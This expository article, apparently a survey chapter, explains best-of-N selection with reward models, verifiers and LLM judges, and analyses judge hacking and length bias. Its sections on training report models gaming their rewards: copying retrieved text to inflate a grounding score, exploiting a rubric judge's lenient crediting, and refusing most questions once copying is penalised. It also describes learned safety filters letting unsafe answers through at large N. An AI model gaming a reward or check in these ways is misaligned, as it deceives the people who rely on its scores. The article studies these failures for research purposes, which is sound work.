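# Length bias and judge hacking in best-of-N selection with learned verifiers

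## Best-of-N selection and the learned judges that do the choosing

Best-of-N selection improves a language model's answers without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt N times, a second model (the judge) scores the answers, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. The method works because a language model that gets a question wrong on one attempt will often get it right on another. The judge has learned from examples what a good answer looks like, but some of what it has learned is wrong. It may score an answer higher for being long, neatly formatted or confident in tone, whether or not the answer is any better. Length bias is a change in score that comes from length alone. Judge hacking occurs when selection favors answers that benefit from the judge's errors, so that scores rise while the answers stop improving.

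### Sampling and the selection rule

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt therefore yields different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token and the N answers would be nearly identical, so best-of-N selection needs a higher temperature.

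The model that writes the answers is the generator, and each of the N answers is a candidate. In their survey of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write x for a prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score of that answer. In this notation the rule is to draw y₁, …, y_N from the generator and return

y* = the candidate yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ).

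Best-of-N selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes it as a way of using more inference-time computation and not as a form of training. Here, "judge" means any learned model that supplies the score r or picks among the candidates by some other verdict.

If each candidate for a question is independently correct with probability p, then at least one of N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the highest accuracy that selection can reach. With p = 0.3 and N = 5, this ceiling is 0.83, compared with 0.3 for a random pick. How close selection gets to the ceiling depends on the judge. When questions vary in difficulty, the ceiling is lower than the formula gives for the average p, because extra attempts hardly help on questions that the generator almost never gets right.

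### Reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. Its training data are comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of two raises it to 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual design, a language model with a small extra layer that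 converts its internal state at the last token of the answer into the score.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts need not share a scale. This isn't a problem for best-of-N selection, which compares only candidates for the same prompt.

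A more serious limitation is that the label records which answer the person chose but not why. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model answers, in which the question is who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. It is more accurate, but also much longer and more careful in tone. Training on this pair raises the weight of any feature that separates the two answers. To learn to tell accuracy from length, the judge needs other pairs in which the short answer wins.

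### Verifiers

A verifier learns from labels of correctness instead of preferences. Work on verifiers began with grade-school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a generator on math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the known one. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution to a given problem is correct. On new problems, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest probability, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

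Such a model is an outcome verifier, since its training labels depend only on the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning is labeled correct. Cobbe and colleagues also noticed that a small verifier chose well among the solutions of a much larger generator. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the work thoroughly.

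A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which requires more expensive labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. On questions from recent school examinations and mathematics competitions, with 100 candidates per question, selection by the process model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a vote among the candidates. The process model and the outcome verifier had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison on identical solutions.

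Multiplying the step scores together penalizes solutions with more steps, even if every step is equally sound. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. Taking the mean over steps, another common choice, removes this penalty. A preference for short or long answers can therefore come from how the step scores are combined as well as from the training data.

Outcome verifiers and process reward models usually output a score directly, whereas a generative verifier first writes out a check of the solution. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained language models on worked checks that end with "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled checks. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution gives the total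 as $8, but the correct total is $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, and the generative verifier scored it 0.0015. When Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) generated the solutions, selection by the generative verifier raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Gemini 1.0 Pro also generated the training checks. Zhang and colleagues gave it a reference solution alongside the solution it was checking, because without the reference many of its checks reached the right verdict by luck. They kept only the checks with correct verdicts. The trained verifier works without a reference solution.

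### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a task, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. It needs no special training to do this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced prompts for three formats that are still common: choosing between two answers, grading one answer from 1 to 10, and grading with a reference answer. Length was evidently a known concern from the start, since the prompt for pairs, which Lambert's textbook reprints, includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

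The formats differ in how many judge calls they need and how finely they separate candidates. Grading each candidate by itself takes only N calls, but the grades are coarse. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge giving whole-number grades tied in 27% of comparisons between attempts at the same programming task. They removed the ties by averaging the grades on a 20-level scale, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Their judge is an ordinary language model with no extra training.

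Comparing candidates in pairs separates them better but takes more comparisons, because N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues save calls by running one quick round and then comparing every candidate only with the few leaders. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, found that even economical tournaments used too much compute. They instead put all the candidates into one prompt and asked the judge for the number of the best one. This format produces no separate score r, and the judge's answer is the selection.

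### Checks that are not learned

Some tasks come with a check that involves no learning, such as a program that runs tests on code or compares a final number with the known answer. These checks can also be wrong, because tests can miss a bug and a solution can match the answer key by accident. But a tidy layout or a longer explanation does not make a failing test pass. When a good check of this kind is available at the time of answering, there is little reason to let a learned judge decide correctness.

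Many tasks have no automatic checker for choosing among candidate answers. Training problems and benchmarks come with answer keys, but people usually ask questions because they don't know the answers. Much of programming has the same problem. SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, grades each repair with hidden tests from the project's maintainers, but a developer with a new bug report has no such tests until someone writes them. In medicine, Kwok and colleagues point to tasks on simulated patient records, where a reliable automatic checker is expensive to build. For advice or summaries, no program can compute quality from a fixed rule. Voting, which returns the most common final answer among the candidates, needs neither a key nor a judge, but it works only when answers are short enough to match.

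### Where best-of-N selection is in use

Much of the recent work concerns agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as typing commands into a computer. Each candidate is then a complete attempt at the task. Kwok and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one attempt. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the selected attempt 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so selection achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, selection raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 84.4%, so this was about a quarter of the possible gain.

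Some products also use best-of-N selection. When a user runs several agents on the same problem, the programming tool Cursor evaluates the finished attempts, recommends one, and adds a comment explaining the choice. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the equivalent of 256 samples per question and a learned scoring model, but the company did not offer this method in the model it released that day.

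Collecting N complete attempts on a user's own machine is awkward because each attempt needs its own copy of the working environment. Bhandari and colleagues therefore apply best-of-N selection at every turn. The generator proposes several next actions, the judge picks one, and only that action runs. This raised accuracy on terminal tasks by 5 to 10%. But their judges were stronger models than their generators, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's own ability to solve the task rather than from selection.

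Reported gains also depend on how attempts are graded. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which presents an open web-browsing agent, reports improvements of more than 20 percentage points from four parallel attempts instead of one. The same LLM judge selected the attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. A failed attempt that the judge mistakes for a success is therefore counted as one, so the reported gain reflects the judge's approval at least as much as the agent's performance.

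### The judge's score and true quality

True quality is what the selection should maximise, such as correctness for a mathematics problem or users' considered preference for a piece of advice. The best-of-N rule maximises the judge's score, r, instead. It picks well to the extent that the highest-scoring candidate is also a good one. When score and quality diverge, drawing more candidates can make the choice worse.

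Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool carpet, and the generator writes four candidate answers. Suppose also that a panel of professional cleaners has tried each answer and rated it from 0 to 10, and that these ratings are the true quality. The judge is a reward model without access to the ratings.

| Candidate (invented) | True quality (0–10) | Length in words | Judge score |
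|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 90 | 1.2 |
| B | 9 | 140 | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | 210 | 1.4 |
| D | 7 | 380 | 2.6 |

Best-of-4 selection returns D, the longest candidate, although B is rated two points higher. The judge scores D 0.6 above B, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means it predicts that 65% of raters would prefer D. Four rows cannot establish that D scored higher because of its length, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete. The judge is still somewhat useful. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, and D's rating of 7 is above the 6.5 that a random pick would average. However, one of its two mistakes is ranking D above B, and that pair decides which answer the user sees.

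## Judge hacking: what it is and why more candidates can make the choice worse

The four answers about the wine stain contain a small case of judge hacking. Suppose we draw N of them at random and keep the one with the highest judge score. Averaging over every possible draw gives the expected judge score and true quality of the kept answer for each N.

| N | Expected judge score of the selected answer | Expected true quality (0–10) |
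|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 7.0 |

Score and quality rise together up to N = 3. Adding a fourth candidate raises the score further but lowers quality by half a point, because D then always beats B.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of reward models, traces the same curve for real answers. It sorts a pool of 256 answers to each prompt by score. The answer in place i from the bottom has the highest score in a random draw of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One pool is therefore enough to calculate the expected score and quality of the selected answer at every n up to 256.

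### A test that compares two values of N

Let P_N be the expected judge score of the answer selected from N candidates, and G_N its expected true quality. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, give a test in these terms. The clearest case of hacking is a pair N₁ < N₂ for which

P_N₂ > P_N₁ and G_N₂ ≤ G_N₁.

The first condition holds almost automatically. Adding candidates to a set can't lower its highest score, so P_N never falls as long as the candidates come from the same generator and prompt. A rising judge score is therefore no evidence that the answers are improving. Finding out whether they are requires measuring G_N with something other than the judge, such as an answer key, human raters or a much stronger evaluator.

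A fall in G_N is easier to interpret than a stall, which can occur either because the judge makes errors or because every candidate is already correct. Comparing the judge with a perfect selector on the same candidates separates the two cases. If the perfect selector would have found better answers, the judge's errors caused the stall. Even then, those errors may have no pattern for selection to exploit, since a judge that assigned scores at random would also produce a rising P_N and a flat G_N.

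### Random error, weak bias and deliberate deception

Ordinary random error in the judge's scores makes the winner look better than it is, but it doesn't make selection harmful. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 64 candidates will then score about 3.3 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.7 points above average, compared with 2.3 for a perfect judge's pick. The winner is still much better than a random pick, and a larger N would improve it further.

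This depends on extreme errors being very rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes selection at large N when true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, the selected answer's quality approaches the limit. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, it eventually returns to that of a random pick, because the top score nearly always belongs to an answer with an enormous error, and the error is unrelated to quality. In this last case, even purely random error meets the test for judge hacking.

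A systematic bias can also be too weak to matter. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 points to any answer with a bulleted list, as it may also do for longer answers. The bonus changes which answer is selected only when the top two candidates are within 0.05 points of each other. If such close scores are rare, G_N keeps rising despite the bias, and there is no hacking. But the top scores usually get closer together as N grows, so a small bonus changes the selection more often.

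Judge hacking also differs from deliberately writing text to fool the judge, because it needs only ordinary candidates and a rule that picks the highest score.

### When the generator never saw the judge

In best-of-N selection, the generator produces the same mix of answers whether N is 1 or 1,000. The term "hacking" still applies, even though the generator is not trained against the judge, because the search over candidates optimizes for the judge's score. Gui and colleagues describe the result as a regression "caused entirely by the selection budget", which the user can reverse by lowering N.

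Best-of-N selection can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it was, because the answer must appear among the N candidates before the judge can pick it. If the generator uses a trick in one answer out of 10,000, the trick appears in at most 0.64% of selected answers when N = 64. Training has no such limit, so a generator trained against the judge can learn to use the trick every time.

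Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as facts that a medical answer should mention. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

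With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The judge often credited a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or accepted a claim that the answer merely implied. The mix of mistakes stayed roughly the same throughout training, so the model was mainly exploiting existing weaknesses more often rather than finding new ones. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

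However, the strong judge did not solve the problem. On medical questions, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding, so a judge can apply its instructions correctly and still be a poor measure of quality.

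The same thing happened in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from passages that a search has found. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a common reward for such systems, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model considers supported by the passages. A sentence copied from the passages is almost always supported. If s_c is the support rate of copied sentences, s_a that of sentences the model writes itself, and ρ the share of sentences copied, then

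reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

As long as copied sentences are supported more often than the model's own, copying more raises the reward, even if the model's own sentences get no more reliable. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, and the copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of reference answers that appeared in the model's text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. When they added a penalty for copying, the model copied little but declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

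Pham and colleagues also examined answers from before training. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more already earned a higher reward, for every model and dataset they tried. They did not test best-of-N selection, but a checker used to pick among these answers would tend to pick the ones that copied more, even though the generator had not been trained against it.

### How far selection moves the answers

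Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed to know the true quality of more answers than human raters could have judged, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the humans. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then selected answers or trained a model with a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. This design makes true quality easy to measure, but because the gold model is itself a reward model, it may share weaknesses with the proxies that people do not have. The measured gap between score and quality would then be too small.

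To compare best-of-N selection with training, they needed a common measure of how far each method moves the generator from its original behavior. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become. For best-of-N selection it has a simple form. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's answers that score below it. The best of N candidates has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its rank has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

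KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 64 this is about 3.2 nats (units of natural logarithm), and doubling a large N adds only about 0.7. The expression is an upper bound on the KL, although researchers treated it as exact until later work corrected this. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses it as a bound. The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie. At temperature zero, where all the candidates are the same, the true KL is 0 for any N.

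With d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold model's score under best-of-N selection, measured from its starting value, with the curve

gain = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sums up the finding as a gold reward that rises like the square root of the KL and then declines. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at d = a/b, where the KL is four times as large as at the peak.

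The decline is slow because the KL grows with the logarithm of N. If the peak comes at N = 64, the gain on the fitted curve is still 87% of its peak at N = 1,000 and vanishes only near N = 900,000. Generating somewhat too many candidates may therefore mostly waste computation. But the curve is only a fit to data, so it does not show why quality declines or whether it must.

### When there is a single best N

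Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true quality falls while the judge's score and the KL divergence keep rising. Their theorem gives conditions under which average true quality either moves in only one direction as N increases or reverses direction exactly once.

The selection method must meet two conditions. When N increases, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability must increase with its score, and so must the rate at which its log-probability changes with N. Best-of-N selection meets both. Going from N₁ to N₂ candidates multiplies the density at rank u by (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁), and the log-density changes with N at a rate of 1/N + log u. Both the multiplier and the rate increase with u. The rate is positive only for u above e^(−1/N), so at N = 64, an additional candidate makes only the top 1.6% of answers more likely.

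Under the theorem, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed.

Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct only if its rank is between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 0.9 and 0.99. The probability of selecting a correct answer is then 0.5^N − 0.2^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N. This probability changes direction twice, falling from 39% at N = 1 to 36% at N = 3, rising to 71% at N = 25, and then falling toward zero.

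The missing condition is in the work of Gui and colleagues. They write Q(u) for the average true quality of answers at rank u, so that

G_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du,

and prove that G_N can't have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more candidates never hurt on average. If Q has a single peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, there is a single best N. The example with two separate bands of correct answers breaks this condition.

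The integral also shows why a judge can look accurate overall and still fail at selection. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers nearly half the time. A judge that errs only within that 1% will do well on almost any test of ordinary pairs, because those pairs rarely include such an answer.

### A contest between the best correct and the best incorrect answer

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how Q falls at the top for questions with a definite right answer. If each candidate is correct with probability p, then N candidates include about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. The judge picks a correct answer exactly when the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored incorrect one, so the average scores of correct and incorrect answers don't directly affect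 the choice.

With two candidates, the judge's choice matters only when one is correct and the other isn't. Accuracy therefore improves from N = 1 to N = 2 if the judge ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the outcome depends on whether the highest score grows faster among correct or incorrect answers. Each of these two comparisons can favor either group, which gives four regimes.

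| Judge usually ranks correct above incorrect | Top score that wins at very large N | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises toward 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls, then recovers |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls toward 0% (judge hacking) |
| No | Incorrect | Falls toward 0% |

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution within each group, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones. The highest of N scores is then roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). The mean contributes the same amount at every N, while the contribution of the standard deviation keeps growing. If incorrect answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, they lose at small N and win at large N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover

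N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

A judge might give correct answers scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. It would rank 72% of correct-incorrect pairs correctly. By the formula, the crossover is at N = exp(1/0.32), or about 23.

This leading-order estimate keeps only the term that dominates at very large N. Yano and colleagues describe N* as the point where the incorrect maximum catches up, not as the exact best N. Their fuller version counts correct and incorrect candidates separately, which moves the crossover to about 46 if half the candidates are correct. The table compares the simple estimate with the accuracy computed from the two distributions by numerical integration, again with half the candidates correct.

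| N | Highest correct score (estimate) | Highest incorrect score (estimate) | Accuracy of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 67% |
| 23 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 64 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 59% |
| 256 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 49% |

Accuracy peaks near N = 8, well before the estimated crossover, because beyond that point extra candidates help the incorrect side more than the correct side. It does not fall to 50%, the accuracy of a random pick, until just before N = 256, because √(2 log N) overestimates the top scores at moderate N. In this example, the formula gets the general pattern right but does not accurately predict the best N or the point where selection becomes worse than chance.

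Under these distributions, an answer that the judge scores at 2 is correct about 70% of the time, the highest rate at any score. An answer that scores above 3.9 is more likely to be wrong than right. Q therefore has a single peak, as Gui and colleagues' condition requires, and there is one best N.

A judge can also do worse than a perfect selector without being hacked. When correct candidates eventually win as N grows, a perfect selector's failure rate shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, the judge's failure rate shrinks only about as fast as a power of N. Slow improvement in accuracy is therefore not evidence that accuracy is about to fall.

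### What the scores of real reward models look like

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of 10,000 answers per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2. Correct answers had the higher average score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average but incorrect answers' scores varied more, a combination that leads to judge hacking if scores are normally distributed.

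This does not mean that selection fails on 70% of problems. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, while accuracy on the problems where hacking occurred fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The three other reward models with full reported figures followed the same pattern. Because the subset includes only problems where hacking occurred, the drop shows how severe the damage can be but not how common it is.

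Much of the discrepancy can come from differences in the crossover point, N*. When the spreads of the two groups are nearly equal, N* can exceed any number of candidates a user would draw. Yano and colleagues report the means and variances of scores for one generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a set of competition mathematics problems. With these figures, the formula gives a crossover of about 4 for a reward model called RAMO and one in the thousands or higher for the Skywork model. These values are rough because N* differs from problem to problem and many of the score distributions were skewed rather than normal. But they suggest that the choice of judge matters far more than any general rule about N, including rules that stop sampling early.

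Gui and colleagues found fewer failures. On public pools of 32 answers per prompt, with several reward models and subjects, average accuracy rarely declined, and only in code generation. They also tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem. None produced a statistically supported decline when it could read both the question and the answer, but one did when the researchers hid the question. Its best N on the harder set fell from 64 to 4, and its accuracy at N = 256 was 6 percentage points below the peak. The two studies are compatible because Gui and colleagues used far fewer candidates and averaged over prompts, so gains on most problems could hide losses on some. Accuracy could also decline at N above 256, which they did not test.

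### Robot actions and learned safety filters

The same effect appears outside text. Khattar and colleagues worked with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects, then scored the selected movement with the accurate simulator to get its "clean" score. The judge was not a learned model, but the design measures true quality unusually precisely, at least for the next few moments of movement.

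On an apple-placing task, the judge's score kept rising between N = 5 and N = 50 while the clean score of the selected movements fell. On a frying-pan task, the judge's score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while the clean score fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing the results. Across all 60 cases, the robot completed the task safely 43.8% of the time with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% when the accurate simulator made the choice. On average, selecting with the faulty judge still improved safe completion, but by only about half as much as selecting with the accurate simulator.

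In two groups of tasks in this study, safe completion dropped sharply at large N, but the judge's average score dropped too, so this deterioration was not judge hacking. This can happen with robots because different choices lead to different situations, so the candidates no longer come from the same distribution.

The researchers saw a more direct sign of exploitation in saved decisions, where they could vary N over the same candidates. They let the judge reject every movement it predicted to be unsafe and then choose the best of the rest. The judge chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. With more candidates, it had more chances to choose a movement whose danger it could not detect.

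This problem arises in language models when a system removes unsafe answers with a learned filter and then picks the highest-scored answer that remains. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze it by comparing the best safe answer with the best unsafe answer that passes the filter. With enough candidates, the system can be almost certain to return an unsafe answer even if the filter's average error is very small. Suppose that 1% of the generator's answers are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer could. The system then returns an unsafe answer with probability of at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

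Wachi and colleagues used a small open model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, and ranked those that passed with the reward model Beaver. A separate classifier, which can also be wrong, judged whether the selected answer was unsafe. The unsafe share of selected answers rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. In nearly all the failures at N = 256, a safe answer was available but scored lower than the unsafe one.

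They then replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model and kept the same candidates, filter and safety labels. With this judge, the unsafe share fell as N grew, to 6.8% at N = 256. The same unsafe answers passed the filter, but Skywork ranked them above the safe ones less than half as often as Beaver had.

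## Length bias: what counts as bias and what counts as a fair preference for detail

Best-of-N selection favors answers the judge overrates, and one of the best-documented judge errors is a preference for long answers. But a long answer sometimes deserves its higher score because it covers more. Published figures for length bias also measure different things, and some are irrelevant to selection.

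### Three measures of length dependence

The pooled correlation is the correlation between score and length across all answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the same correlation among candidates for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The causal effect of length is the change in score when someone lengthens an answer without changing its content, and only this effect counts as length bias here.

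An invented data set shows how far apart the two correlations can be. The judge scores three candidates for each of three prompts.

| Prompt (invented) | Length in words (judge score) | Length of selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What year did the Titanic sink? | 14 (1.0), 22 (0.0), 24 (1.5) | 24 |
| How long should I boil an egg? | 70 (2.0), 110 (3.0), 120 (1.5) | 110 |
| Should I lease or buy a car? | 260 (4.5), 280 (3.0), 360 (4.0) | 260 |

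The correlation between length and score is 0.85 across all nine answers but exactly zero within each prompt. The pooled correlation is high only because the car question gets both longer answers and higher scores than the Titanic question. Selection picks the longest candidate for one prompt, the middle one for another and the shortest for the third.

Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount does not affect the choice. Adding 6 points to each of the Titanic scores would change the pooled correlation from 0.85 to −0.40, but the same three answers would win. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about regressions of score on length. A pooled regression mixes the relation within prompts with the relation between prompts, so shifting all the scores for a prompt changes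 the regression result but not the behavior of a generator trained against the judge.

Much of the variation in real judge scores is between prompts, so it can't affect which candidate wins on a given prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, split each score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. When GPT-5 graded answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, 74% of the variance in scores was between prompts and only 26% was between candidates for the same prompt.

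Early evidence for length bias often came from pooled data. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their lengths and took the strong upward trend as a sign of bias. But pooling different groups of answers can produce a misleading trend. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied components inside a language model that seemed to track unfairness, and found a pooled correlation of −0.76 between their output and answer length. This correlation came from combining groups whose average answer lengths differed about 38-fold, and further tests ruled out length as the explanation.

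Pooling answers across categories can also hide stronger correlations within them. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) is an audit of sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, in Google's Gemini models. The correlation between an answer's length and the judges' sycophancy score was 0.18 across 1,200 answers, but above 0.5 within two of the audit's categories. The audit's results do not show whether the judges reacted to length or the longer answers were in fact more sycophantic.

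The within-prompt correlation between length and score also doesn't settle whether a judge is biased, because long and short candidates usually differ in content. The correlation can be positive for a judge that ignores length if the longer candidates are more complete. It can be zero for a biased judge if the longer candidates are worse and the bonus for length offsets their lower quality.

Measuring the causal effect requires changing the answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as the average of

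r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without it),

where the two versions of the answer are otherwise identical. They used a language model to rewrite answers, but the rewriting also changed other things, such as fixing typos. So they rewrote each answer a second time to restore the attribute, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Any change that the rewriter makes in both directions then cancels out.

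Reber and colleagues checked the method on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, for which length should not matter. They found almost no effect of length, even when they chose the reviews so that positive ones tended to be longer. On leading reward models of 2024, the method gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported length bias was an artifact of such comparisons. Their own estimates depend on the rewriter being able to lengthen an answer without adding substance, which is hard to verify.

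### The argument that length bias harms selection

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The judge's score rises with an answer's length, with content held fixed.
2. True quality does not rise with length, with content held fixed.
3. Selection keeps the answer with the highest score.
4. Therefore, the selected answers are longer without being better.

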